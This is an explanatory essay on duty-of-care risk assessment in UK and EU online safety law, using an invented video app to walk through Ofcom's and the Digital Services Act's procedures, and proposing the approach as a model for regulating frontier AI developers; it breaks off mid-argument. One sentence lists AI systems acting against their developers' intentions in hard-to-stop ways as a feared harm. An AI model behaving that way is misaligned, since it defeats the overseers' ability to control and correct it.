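# Duty-of-care risk assessment in online safety as a model for regulating frontier AI developers

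## What a duty of care is and how it came to online safety

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to prevent harm to others. Judges developed the idea to decide who should pay for an accident. The UK Parliament later wrote such duties into statutes for landowners, employers, waste carriers and others. Since the early 2020s, the UK and the European Union have regulated online platforms in much the same way. The law requires a firm to find out what harm its service may cause and to take proportionate steps against it, but lets the firm choose most of those steps. Laws for the companies that build the most capable AI models now follow a similar pattern, so the experience with platforms offers some evidence, though imperfect, of how these laws will work.

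### Negligence and its limits

The older duty belongs to negligence, the branch of English law that lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness injures them. Lorna Woods and William Perrin's *Online harm reduction* (2019), the report that made the full case for a duty of care on social media, sets out four things the claimant must prove: that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care, that this failure caused the damage, and that the damage was not too remote or unforeseeable. A customer who is hurt slipping on a floor that a shopkeeper mopped without putting out a warning sign could probably prove all four.

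Online harm is seldom like the wet floor example. English judges distinguish sharply between making matters worse for someone and failing to protect them, and generally only the first leads to liability. Leggatt and Burrows (2024) applied this rule in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*. Police officers attended a crash on black ice, put out a warning sign, swept up the debris, then took the sign away and left. Less than half an hour later, two drivers died in a collision on the same ice. The two Supreme Court justices called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to society at large, but the widow of one of the drivers had no claim in negligence because the officers had left the road no more dangerous than they found it.

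When one user torments another, a social media company can similarly say that it did not write the messages. Much of what follows depends on whether the way it built the service made matters worse. Woods and Perrin also pointed out that courts are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and rarely hold a defendant liable for what a third party did. Ministers conceded much of this in the UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), acknowledging that a claimant may struggle to establish that the company owed a duty, to show that its activities caused the harm, or to get hold of the facts.

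### Duties that Parliament sets

Parliament can remove these obstacles by passing a statute that states who owes the duty, whom it protects and which kinds of harm it covers. A firm can then breach the duty without anyone being hurt. A regulator usually enforces a statutory duty, although the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which requires occupiers of land to look after their visitors, has no regulator. Where there is one, it assesses whether the firm took enough care, and nobody has to prove that the firm's carelessness injured a particular person.

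The best-known and most relevant British example is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. It requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under this qualification, an employer may decline a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and does not breach the duty by failing to guard against a danger nobody knew about. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, can investigate, order improvements, prohibit a dangerous activity and, as a last resort, prosecute. It also approves codes of practice, which list measures a firm can take to meet a broadly worded duty.

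Before the Act, governments had long legislated one hazard at a time. The economist Sidney Webb complained early in the twentieth century that "each successive statute aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil" (quoted in Sirrs, 2016, *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*). By the 1960s almost five hundred sets of detailed regulations were in force, many of them obsolete, and some 8 million workers were still not covered. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens because it feared that factory law could not keep up with social and technological change (OSHwiki, *Regulating occupational health and safety*). The committee found that a new regulation took an average of five years from first draft to promulgation. One had taken fifteen, which the committee called "manifestly absurd" (History of OSH, *Reflections on Robens*).

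Under the new approach, employers had to prepare a written safety policy, and businesses asked the regulator for a template. History of OSH records that officials at first refused because they thought the value lay in the thinking that went into the policy, and that a template would produce "cut and paste" paperwork. They later relented and published guidance, mainly to help smaller firms. This is an early example of the worry about box-ticking, which means producing the required documents without changing the product or learning anything about its risks. The officials' dilemma has no neat solution, because a small firm with no safety staff needs to be told what a decent assessment looks like, but that guidance also makes it easier to copy one.

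### The Woods and Perrin proposal

Woods is a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and Perrin is a former civil servant who helped create Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. In February 2018 they began publishing blog posts on social media regulation with the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. A few months earlier, the government had issued a Green Paper that described many online harms but offered few definite policies against them.

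Public debate at the time often centred on whether Facebook and its rivals were publishers, responsible for everything on their sites, or carriers, responsible for none of it. Woods and Perrin thought this question was unproductive. They compared a social network to a place such as an office, bar or theme park, which the law already expects its operator to keep reasonably safe. They drew on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had argued in 1999 that computer code, like architecture, permits some conduct and prevents other conduct. *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) argued that because a company chooses its code, its terms of service and how many people it pays to enforce them, it should be responsible for the reasonably foreseeable risks of those choices.

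Woods and Perrin took the wording of the 1974 Act, including "so far as is reasonably practicable", and its division of labour, in which Parliament names the broad harms, the firm chooses how to address them, and the regulator judges whether the firm's choice was reasonable. The Act also protects people who do not work for the employer but may be affected by the business. Woods and Perrin wanted the same protection for, say, a woman whose intimate pictures someone posts on a service she has never joined.

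The first version of the proposal covered only services with more than about a million users. By January 2019 they had dropped that threshold, partly because children can come to terrible harm on a small network and partly because even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules. A firm's size would instead affect how much it had to do. They proposed Ofcom as the regulator and fines set as a proportion of turnover. Individuals could not sue under the new duty, but approved bodies could bring a "super-complaint" about a company's systems.

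They opposed detailed rules mainly because social media companies change their software constantly, often more than once a day. Users cannot see most of these changes. A rule written for today's product may be out of date by the time it takes effect, and a long controlled trial of a feature may outlast the feature. They also doubted that anybody could write enough rules, because too many different things happen on a large network, as they do in a park or a pub. They argued that a general duty would be "simple, broadly based and largely future-proof". For harms that were likely but unproven, they relied on a version of the precautionary principle that British officials had worked out after the health scares of the 1990s. It allows a possibly harmful activity to go ahead under controls while researchers gather more evidence.

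By their own account, the 1974 system of workplace law does not leave everything to the employer. Where the risks are very great, as at sites that could suffer a major chemical accident, regulations spell out what to do, and some activities need consent or a licence before they start. The model they borrowed from therefore always combined a general duty for most workplaces with firmer rules for the more dangerous ones.

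### Content rules and duties on systems

The slogan for this approach was "system not content". Suppose lawmakers are worried about posts that encourage extreme dieting. They could pass a content rule, which specifies material that a firm must remove, block or allow. The rule might require firms to delete, within 24 hours of a complaint, any post that promotes starvation as a way to lose weight. A firm would then need a definition of such posts, a complaints button and enough moderators. Compliance would be fairly easy to check post by post.

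Or they could require the firm to examine how its feed recommends such posts. The firm would then have to ask whether a fourteen-year-old who lingers on one diet video gets forty more that week, and whether that happens because the ranking software rewards anything that holds attention. Each video might be lawful and, on its own, fairly harmless. The remedy may be to change the ranking or break up long runs of similar videos, without deleting anything. The deletion rule would not require the firm to change its feed.

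Woods and Perrin saw two advantages in the second approach. It can work on large services because nobody has to judge every item, and it poses less of a threat to free speech because the state does not list forbidden posts. It also fitted the European law of the time, which shielded hosts from liability for material they did not know about but did not rule out duties on how they ran their services.

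Regulating a system cannot be fully separated from judging its content, because deciding that a feed is doing harm means deciding that what it recommends is harmful, at least in bulk and to some people. *The Online Harms White Paper* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2019) gives the example of an employer who sees a floorboard sticking up and gets it fixed without first working out whether someone will break a leg or merely twist an ankle. This is a good answer to the demand that every harm be defined precisely in advance, but it works less well for speech. Fixing a floorboard removes nothing people value, whereas the feature that spreads diet videos may also spread recipes and advice from people who have recovered from an eating disorder.

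### The White Paper of 2019

By March 2019 two parliamentary committees, the children's charity NSPCC, the UK's Chief Medical Officers and the Labour Party had all endorsed a statutory duty of care. The government adopted it in the White Paper that April. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to keep users safe and to prevent activity on their services from directly harming other people. An independent regulator would write codes of practice, and a company could depart from a code if it showed that its alternative would work at least as well. In *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care*, Woods and Perrin (2021) described their own model as the basis of the government's approach, and the language of the White Paper supports this claim.

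In their June 2019 response, Woods and colleagues nonetheless complained that the White Paper sorted its proposed codes by eleven types of content and relied heavily on taking posts down after complaints. A firm would have to categorise a post before it knew which code applied. Woods and colleagues wanted codes about processes and how harm arises. They also objected to giving the Home Secretary a role in codes on speech, even extreme speech. The duty of care thus entered British policy with many content rules attached, so the later regime is not a pure test of the method.

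### The assessment cycle

Regimes of this kind differ in scope and vocabulary, but they put firms through much the same cycle. With the dieting example it runs as follows:

1. Identify. Staff list the ways the service could cause harm, and to whom. One entry is that the feed may push diet videos at teenagers with eating disorders.
2. Assess. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, using complaints, internal data, outside research and perhaps test accounts.
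3. Mitigate. The firm chooses mitigations, steps that make the harm less likely or less severe, in proportion to the risk. What remains afterwards is the residual risk.
4. Record. Staff write down the risks, the evidence and the reasons for their choices. This document is the risk assessment.
5. Review. They return to it at intervals, and when the firm plans a significant change to the product.
6. Face the regulator. Officials can ask for the record, question it, demand changes and impose penalties.

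Woods and Perrin proposed a more exacting process, which they called a harm reduction cycle and likened to pollution control. As Woods outlined it in October 2018, the regulator would consult on a common template for measuring harm. Each company would measure harm, publish the result as a baseline, publish a plan for reducing harm, carry out the plan and measure again. If harm had not fallen, the company would have to produce a new plan, and the regulator might conclude that the company was failing in its duty. Woods and Perrin did not want constant monitoring of users and thought statistical sampling and complaint logs would be enough.

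The second measurement distinguishes this from ordinary risk paperwork. A firm can follow all six steps above, in good faith and in great detail, without anyone finding out whether fewer teenagers saw the videos.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The severe harms people fear from these models include help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, and systems that act against their developers' intentions in ways that are hard to stop. These models are hard to regulate because they change within months, their developers know far more about them than any official does, and conclusive proof of danger might come only when a disaster happens. A duty to assess and reduce risk lets lawmakers act without prescribing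 how to build a model.

Private lawsuits can address only some of the harm AI causes. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement on how English law treats harm from AI. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable in negligence for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. But the panel thought liability highly likely when AI acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If someone else deliberately misuses the AI, the developer will probably not be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse, as Pinsent Masons reported in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.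 The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

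## How the UK and EU duties work, step by step

Woods and Perrin proposed one general duty, but the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* has a chapter headed "duties of care" with separate duties to assess risks, reduce them, keep records, handle complaints and protect free expression. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) uses the term "due diligence obligations", but requires the largest platforms to follow much the same cycle.

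Tarn is an invented company used here to illustrate the two laws. It runs a short-video app with 9 million monthly users in the UK and 50 million in the EU, some as young as 13. Users can set up profiles, comment, repost and send each other private messages. Most of what they watch comes from a feed that ranks videos by how long each person will probably keep watching. Tarn plans to replace the ranking model in the spring.

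### What a UK firm must assess

The UK duties cover search engines and what Ofcom's *Annex 2 Legal framework* calls user-to-user services, on which people can encounter material that other users have posted. Tarn runs a user-to-user service, as does a hobbyist with a small fishing forum. Both must assess the risk of illegal content, whatever their size. A new service has three months from launch to do so, according to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

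The Act lists more than 130 "priority" offences. Ofcom groups them into 18 kinds, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation, fraud, encouraging suicide, foreign interference and animal cruelty. Tarn must assess each kind separately. It must estimate how likely its users are to come across such material and how likely someone is to use the app to commit the offence or make it easier. It must also consider any other crime it has reason to expect on the service.

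For each of these, the Act requires Tarn's staff to consider who uses the app, how quickly and widely the algorithms spread material, which features carry more risk, how the business model raises or lowers that risk, and how people might use the app in unintended ways.

If children are likely to use the service, the firm must carry out a second assessment and record it separately. This assessment covers lawful material, which the Act divides into three classes. "Primary priority" content includes pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. "Priority" content includes bullying and violent material. "Non-designated" content is anything else that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Tarn must consider different age groups separately and examine features such as tools that let adults search for and contact children,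 or videos that start automatically and keep children watching.

Both assessments must be "suitable and sufficient". Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) defines this as containing every element the Act lists, being specific to the service and reflecting its risks accurately. Even a long assessment fails this standard if it would fit any video app equally well.

### Ofcom's four steps

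Firms may use their own method, but Ofcom recommends one with four steps. Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles* applies the same method to the children's assessment.

Tarn first works out what it has to assess, and Ofcom does part of this work for it. Ofcom gathered evidence over four years on the causes and effects of illegal harm online and published it as a Register of Risks. It then condensed the strongest findings into Risk Profiles, which firms must take into account. A firm answers a page of yes-or-no questions about its service, and each "yes" gives it a risk factor to consider. Tarn answers "yes" for social media, child users, user profiles, direct messages, comments, reposting and recommender systems, among others. Ofcom warns that groomers can use profiles to pick out children. It also links social media to every kind of illegal harm, although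 it concedes that this may partly reflect how much researchers have studied social media.

The second step is to gather evidence and choose a risk level. Every firm should consider its "core" evidence: the Risk Profile, user complaints, data about its users, reviews of past incidents, and information on whether its existing controls work. Ofcom generally expects services with more than 7 million UK users to go further, for example by testing products, analysing moderation results, commissioning research, consulting outside experts or hiring an auditor. Suppose Tarn has several risk factors for content that encourages suicide but has received hardly any complaints about it. The content may be rare, or the people who see it may not report it. Ofcom tells a firm in this position to look at more evidence, and to choose the higher level if the evidence remains inconclusive.

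The firm then gives each kind of illegal content one of four ratings. In simplified form, Ofcom's general table works like this:

| Risk level | When it would normally fit |
|---|---|
| High | There is evidence of a substantial amount of the content or of harm to many people, or the service has many risk factors and no effective controls. Severe harm can justify this level even if it affects few people. |
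| Medium | There is evidence of a moderate amount of the content or harm, or the service has several risk factors and the firm cannot show that its controls work. |
| Low | The firm has looked for the harm, found no evidence of it and has few or no risk factors, or it has comprehensive controls and evidence that they are very effective. |
| Negligible | The harm is impossible or extremely unlikely, for example because users cannot post images. |

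The number of users matters too, but Ofcom does not treat a large audience as a strong sign of high risk by itself. It also tells firms not to apply the table mechanically.

Ofcom provides more specific tables for grooming and for images of child sexual abuse and links to them. Children can use Tarn, adults can message them privately, and profiles may reveal who is a child. This combination would normally make Tarn high risk for grooming, even if nobody has ever reported a case. The rule is a precaution against a crime that often goes unreported, and it prevents a firm from treating a lack of complaints as proof of safety. Tarn can still choose a lower risk level, but it needs strong reasons.

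These ratings describe the service with its existing controls in place. If Tarn already has an excellent system for detecting abuse images and can show that it works, the rating may be lower. To learn how dangerous the product would be without that system, a reader has to look in the written explanation.

In the third step, the firm chooses its mitigations, puts them in place and records them. In the fourth, it reports the findings to its senior decision-makers, monitors whether the measures work, tracks the residual risk and reviews the assessment. Ofcom recommends a review at least every 12 months and wants one named person to be responsible for the process.

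### From the rating to a change in the product

The Act ties each assessment to safety duties. For illegal content, Tarn must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the priority kinds, and to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks of crime and harm that its assessment identified. It must also minimize how long priority illegal content stays up, and swiftly take down any illegal content it learns of. What counts as proportionate depends on the assessment's findings and on the firm's size and capacity.

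The takedown requirement resembles an ordinary content rule, but the other duties also cover the design of features and algorithms, terms of use, moderation, user support and staff policies. To reduce the grooming risk, for example, Tarn could stop suggesting children's accounts to strangers and block private messages to children from anyone outside their contacts. These changes affect everyone who uses the app, including people who have never posted anything illegal.

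Because the Act ties some of these duties to the risks a firm has "identified", a firm that overlooks a risk also reduces its own duties. For non-designated content, the duties to protect children explicitly cover only the kinds that the firm's assessment has identified. A cynical firm therefore has a reason not to look hard for risks. The Act partly counters this by making a careless assessment a breach in itself, and by requiring firms to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content whatever their assessments found. However, a risk missing from an assessment is harder to spot than one that was assessed badly.

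Most firms will consult Ofcom's codes of practice to decide what to do. Some measures apply to every service. Others apply only to services of a certain size, with certain features, or with a medium or high risk of either a particular harm or at least two kinds of harm. Tarn's own risk ratings therefore help determine which measures Ofcom recommends to it.

The law treats a firm that adopts all the measures applicable to it as complying with the duties those measures address. This safe harbour gives the firm some certainty, but it has led to a dispute about whether codes turn the duty into a checklist. Tarn can take other measures if it records what it did and explains how this meets the duty. It must also consider users' privacy and freedom of expression, and Ofcom must be satisfied that the alternative is robust enough.

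The safe harbour covers the safety measures but not the risk assessment. Ofcom issues guidance on the assessment, and following it helps a firm comply but does not guarantee compliance. If Tarn wrongly rates grooming as low risk, it may adopt every measure on its list and still miss some that it needs.

An accurate assessment can also reveal risks that the codes don't address. Ofcom acknowledges that its recommended measures may not eliminate every risk a firm finds, and it "encourages" additional ones. A firm can therefore record a residual risk accurately, do nothing more about it and still be within the safe harbour. Woods and Perrin's harm reduction cycle would have required a new plan if harm had not fallen.

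### The diet videos under UK law

Some of the videos in Tarn's dieting feed promote eating disorders. The Act classes these as primary priority content, so Tarn must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering them. Those systems must include highly effective age checks, unless Tarn's terms prohibit the material for all users. Even if they do, Tarn must still keep the videos away from children.

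The rest are ordinary recipes, weigh-ins and exercise routines that may do harm when a vulnerable fourteen-year-old sees forty of them in a week. The Act is less clear about these. The duties to keep harmful content away from children apply only where the content's nature presents the risk, "rather than the fact of its dissemination", so an ordinary recipe video probably falls outside them. But Tarn also has a broader duty to mitigate the risks to children that it has identified, and this duty does not contain the same limit. Its assessment must also consider algorithms and features that affect how long children spend on the service. So it is reasonable to argue that Tarn must deal with the repetition, but the argument takes several steps through the statute, and a reader familiar with the "system not content" slogan might expect the Act to address this harm more directly.

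Tarn could break up runs of similar videos, or stop ranking by watch time for under-18s. It could also rank anything that mentions food far lower, which would be easier to build but would hide the recovery advice too. The Act's duties on free expression are meant to discourage that choice.

### When the feed changes

Tarn must assess the effects of its new ranking model before switching it on in the spring, because the Act requires a further assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation. Ofcom's examples include a new recommender system, a new machine learning model inside an existing one, and a change in what the system is designed to maximise, such as viewing time. Removing a safety measure may also count. A relatively minor change to a large service can count because it affects so many people, but a very minor or routine one should not.

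Companies often test a new ranking model on a fraction of their users before releasing it to everyone. Ofcom wants firms that do this to measure safety alongside engagement, for instance by counting how often people encounter illegal material. If the test suggests a significant effect on risk, Tarn needs a new assessment before full release. This partly answers Woods and Perrin's worry about software that changes daily, because the evidence comes from tests the firm runs anyway. A long series of small adjustments is harder to assess, since each may be routine but together they change the feed considerably. The annual review may be the first time anyone looks at their combined effect.

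### Who reads the UK assessment

At the end, Tarn has a record of each assessment that names who completed it and who approved it, lists the risk factors and evidence, gives a rating with reasons for each kind of content, and describes the existing controls. Tarn must also record which of Ofcom's recommended measures it has adopted, which it plans to adopt, and which it does not plan to adopt.

Tarn's managers should read this record. Ofcom may ask for it, but most firms do not have to send it in. Ofcom plans a register of larger or otherwise notable services with extra duties, but had not published it when it issued its revised guidance in June 2026. Social media services (Category 1) and search services (Category 2A) on the register must give Ofcom a copy of the record and publish a summary of its findings, which social media services must include in their terms of service. Even for a registered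 service, the public gets only the summary and not the full reasoning, so a parent could learn that Tarn rated grooming as high risk without learning what evidence it had.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require the firm to fix it and impose a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of the firm's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If Tarn has qualifying revenue of £500 million, its maximum penalty is £50 million. For any firm with qualifying revenue below £180 million, the maximum is £18 million, so a firm with revenue of £10 million a year could be fined more than its entire annual revenue.

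### The same feed under EU law

The EU requires systemic risk assessments only from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each one. The first assessment is due four months after the Commission notifies the company, and another is due at least once a year after that. With 50 million users, Tarn qualifies. If it had 40 million, it would still have to handle reports of illegal content and complaints from users, but it would not need this assessment.

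Article 34 tells Tarn to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. It lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
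- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes these topics as broad and ambiguous, but notes a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks. Article 34 covers disinformation through elections, public health and its other headings, without mentioning it by name. This broad wording is useful because it covers risks the article doesn't list, but it also gives a company's lawyers reason to worry about what else it might cover.

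Tarn must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. It must examine its recommender system, moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and use of data, along with deliberate manipulation by users. The law has no equivalent of Ofcom's questionnaire and no common four-level scale, so Tarn has to devise more of the method itself, and different platforms may mean different things by "moderate".

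The diet videos are easier to place here than under the UK Act. Their effect on minors and on well-being belongs in the fourth group, and Tarn does not need to decide whether each video is harmful by nature before it considers the effect of forty of them. Tarn also has to examine whether the feed spreads lawful but false claims about a coming election. The UK assessments would cover only the parts of that problem that involve illegal content or harm to children. If Tarn's moderators keep removing recovery advice by mistake, Tarn must assess the risk to free expression too.

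Tarn must carry out a new assessment before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Its replacement ranking model might meet this test, but the EU wording is stricter than the UK's "significant change", so Tarn has more room to argue that the model doesn't meet it. The company must keep the documents supporting each assessment for at least three years.

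Article 35 then requires mitigations that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to the risks. It lists options such as redesigning features, testing and adapting algorithms, changing moderation, limiting advertising, and adding age checks or parental controls. Tarn can choose among these or do something else, provided it pays particular attention to the effects on fundamental rights. One obvious option would be to break up the runs of diet videos. The Act adds a few firm rules to this broad duty. One requires Tarn to offer at least one version of its feed that does not rely on profiling the user, whatever its risk assessment concludes.

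Companies can also sign voluntary codes of conduct. Taking part may count as an appropriate way to reduce a risk but, according to the Act's preamble, does not by itself create a presumption of compliance. The Act has no equivalent of the UK's safe harbour, so Tarn could follow a code in full and the Commission could still find its mitigation inadequate.

### Audit and publication in the EU

At least once a year, Tarn must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with the Act. Article 37 restricts the auditor's other business with the company and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the report must recommend improvements. Tarn then has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not and what it has done instead.

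This means an outside auditor reads the assessment, which the UK Act does not routinely require. The auditor can ask engineers how the feed works and compare their answers with the written account. But Tarn chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also has to judge whether mitigation is "effective", although neither the law nor the industry has settled how to measure that.

Article 42 requires Tarn to send the Commission and its national regulator its risk assessment, an account of its mitigations, the audit report and its response to the audit. It must publish all of these within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive material from the public version, but it must give the authorities the full text and its reasons for the cuts. Vetted researchers can separately request access to internal data to study systemic risks.

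Publication can come more than a year after the assessment is finished. If Tarn finishes its assessment in January and the auditor reports the following January, the public may not see the assessment until that April. By then Tarn will have replaced the ranking model that the assessment describes. The Commission can act before publication.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or £30 million for a company with a turnover of £500 million. Supplying incorrect or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to 1% of turnover.

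### Australia and Canada

Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Amendments by the Greens raised the maximum penalty from 109 million Australian dollars to 5% of a company's global revenue. Smalley reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) that platforms will have to write annual risk assessments and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the legislation "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

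The draft that the government released for comment before these amendments required firms to identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks", according to *Digital duty of care* by the law firm Mallesons. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) judged that the draft was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or media freedom in practice because it defined a safe online environment narrowly, even though the wording on foreseeable risks sounds at least as broad as the EU list.

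Canada's law is still a bill, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026 (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). It would create a Digital Safety Commission. Social media companies would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish it on their service, according to *Canada's Digital Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Blakes. They would also have to block intimate images shared without consent, and content that sexually victimises a child, within 24 hours of identifying it. Both countries' laws extend to AI chatbots.

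The Canadian plan would have more legal effect than a UK risk assessment. The media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) explains in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that large social media services would be banned from offering accounts to under-16s until the Commission approved their plans. This is closer to the consents and licences that British workplace law requires for more dangerous activities. However, the ban might take effect before the regulator is ready to review any plans. In early December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left, and amendments were due in the new year.

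### The main differences between the UK and EU

Ofcom gives firms much more help before they write their risk assessments, through its risk profiles, rating tables and codes. The EU leaves more of the method to the company and relies more on people who check the result afterwards. For Tarn, the UK process is more predictable, while the EU process exposes more of the company's reasoning to criticism.

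| | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risk | All user-to-user and search services in scope, with a second assessment if children are likely to use them | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| What they assess | 18 kinds of priority illegal content, other illegal content, and content harmful to children | Four broad groups of systemic risk, including risks to elections and fundamental rights |
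| Who sets the risk level | The firm, on Ofcom's four-level scale or with its own method; Ofcom can challenge the result | The firm, with no common scale; the auditor and the Commission can challenge the result |
| When a new product triggers an assessment | Before any significant change to design or operation | Before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks |
| What the public sees | A summary, and only from registered Category 1 and 2A services | The assessment, mitigations, audit report and the firm's response, with redactions |
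| Routine independent audit | No; Ofcom suggests it as one possible source of evidence | Yes, at least once a year and at the firm's expense |
| Safe harbour | Yes, for firms that adopt all applicable measures in the codes | No; codes of conduct are voluntary and do not guarantee compliance |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

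## The case for open-ended duties and the charge of vagueness

Lawmakers who worry about Tarn's diet videos could forbid it to show teenagers more than three in a row. Or they could require it to take proportionate steps to protect teenagers, and argue later about whether it did enough. Lawyers call a precise instruction like the three-video limit a rule, and an open-ended one like a statutory duty of care a standard. Defenders of the duty of care think precise rules for platforms would always be out of date. Critics reply that nobody can obey a law without knowing what it requires.

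### What precision costs

In 1992 the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow turned part of this argument into a comparison of costs. With a rule, the lawmaker works out in advance most of what the law requires in each situation, while a standard leaves firms, their lawyers and officials to do most of that work afterwards, case by case. A rule therefore costs more to write than a standard but less to apply.

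Let F be the cost of writing the law, c the cost of each decision about what it requires, and n the number of decisions. The subscripts r and s stand for rule and standard. In total the rule costs F_r + n·c_r and the standard costs F_s + n·c_s, so the rule is cheaper when

n(c_s − c_r) > F_r − F_s

Suppose a detailed rule on video feeds costs £10 million to write and a general duty costs £1 million. Each decision costs £20,000 under the rule and £80,000 under the duty, because the duty requires the firm to get more evidence and legal advice. The rule costs £9 million more to write but saves £60,000 per decision, so it breaks even at 150 decisions. At 300 decisions, the rule costs £16 million in total and the duty costs £25 million.

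Suppose those 300 decisions were spread over five years, and the product changed so fast that officials had to rewrite the rule every year. Writing it five times would cost £50 million, bringing the rule's total cost to £56 million, while the duty would still cost £25 million. To break even, the rule would need about 817 decisions over the five years, or 163 a year, compared with 150 in total before. This calculation illustrates Woods and Perrin's point about constantly changing software.

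The number n should include only decisions that the same rule could settle. *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, puts the number of services covered by the UK Act at more than 100,000 and counts 130 priority offences. If each service made one decision a year and a single rule could settle them all, the rule in the example would easily be the better choice, even if it had to be rewritten annually. But a dating app, a fundraising site and a fishing forum face different questions about grooming. Precise answers for all of them would take many rules, each of which would have to be written separately and would have a much smaller n.

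The comparison also depends on the rule and the standard protecting people equally well. A limit of three diet videos in a row is easy to apply, but Tarn could comply by putting a dance video after every third one. The comparison also depends on the costs being known. Tarn knows how much viewing time it would lose by changing the feed, and Ofcom does not. Tarn gains by exaggerating that loss when the law requires "proportionate" steps, but not once a fixed rule is in force.

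### Regulating how firms plan

A duty to assess risk is a particular sort of standard, because it tells the firm how to decide. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, gave this approach its usual name and studied it in American programmes on food safety, chemical accidents and toxic chemicals. They sort regulation by the stage at which government intervenes. Government can prescribe what a firm does, such as ordering a meat plant to install a certain steriliser, or set a result, such as a maximum level of salmonella. Under management-based regulation, it makes the plant work out where contamination could get in, write a plan for controlling each of those points, and keep records.

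Prescribing technology works when firms are alike and their methods are stable, and a performance target works when government can measure the result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for regulating management when neither condition holds. Platforms differ from one another and change quickly, but some of their results can be measured cheaply. An official can measure how long a reported image stays up, or check whether a stranger can message a test account registered to a thirteen-year-old. Nobody has a cheap, agreed measure of what a feed does to a teenager's state of mind. The theory therefore supports an open duty for the feed and performance targets for the results that can be measured. The US Department of Agriculture similarly combined planning requirements for meat plants with limits on *E. coli* and salmonella.

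Even where the approach suits the problem, firms may not want to look very hard for risks. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million, so the exercise is worth $100,000 to it, before subtracting the cost of the exercise. If there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will uncover a problem that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, and only the public would benefit from the fix, the exercise is worth minus $100,000 to the firm. The firm would not do it voluntarily, and would have reason to do it badly if required to. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case the regulator must check both the quality of the plan and whether the firm carried it out.

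That takes expertise that regulators often lack. Three years after the US began requiring fish processors to write food safety plans, most processors still had plans that did not meet the requirements. Inspectors came once a year, and on about half of these visits the production line they had chosen to inspect was not running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

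A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals did better, though it required firms only to plan reductions, not to make them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. However, a factory saves money by using less solvent, while Tarn would usually lose money by making its feed less absorbing, so the food safety record is probably the better guide. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such methods deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

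### Knowing what is enough

Before the government published its White Paper, the technology lawyer Graham Smith was already arguing that an online duty of care would be too vague. In *A ten point rule of law test*, Smith (2019) pointed out that operators of offline public spaces owe duties about objectively ascertainable injury, are rarely liable for what visitors do to each other, and are never liable for what visitors say to each other. The proposed online duty exceeded all three limits. Smith listed ten things such a law should make reasonably certain, including which effects on a person count as harm, how much risk obliges a firm to act, what it must then do, and whether the likely damage to lawful speech could remove the obligation.

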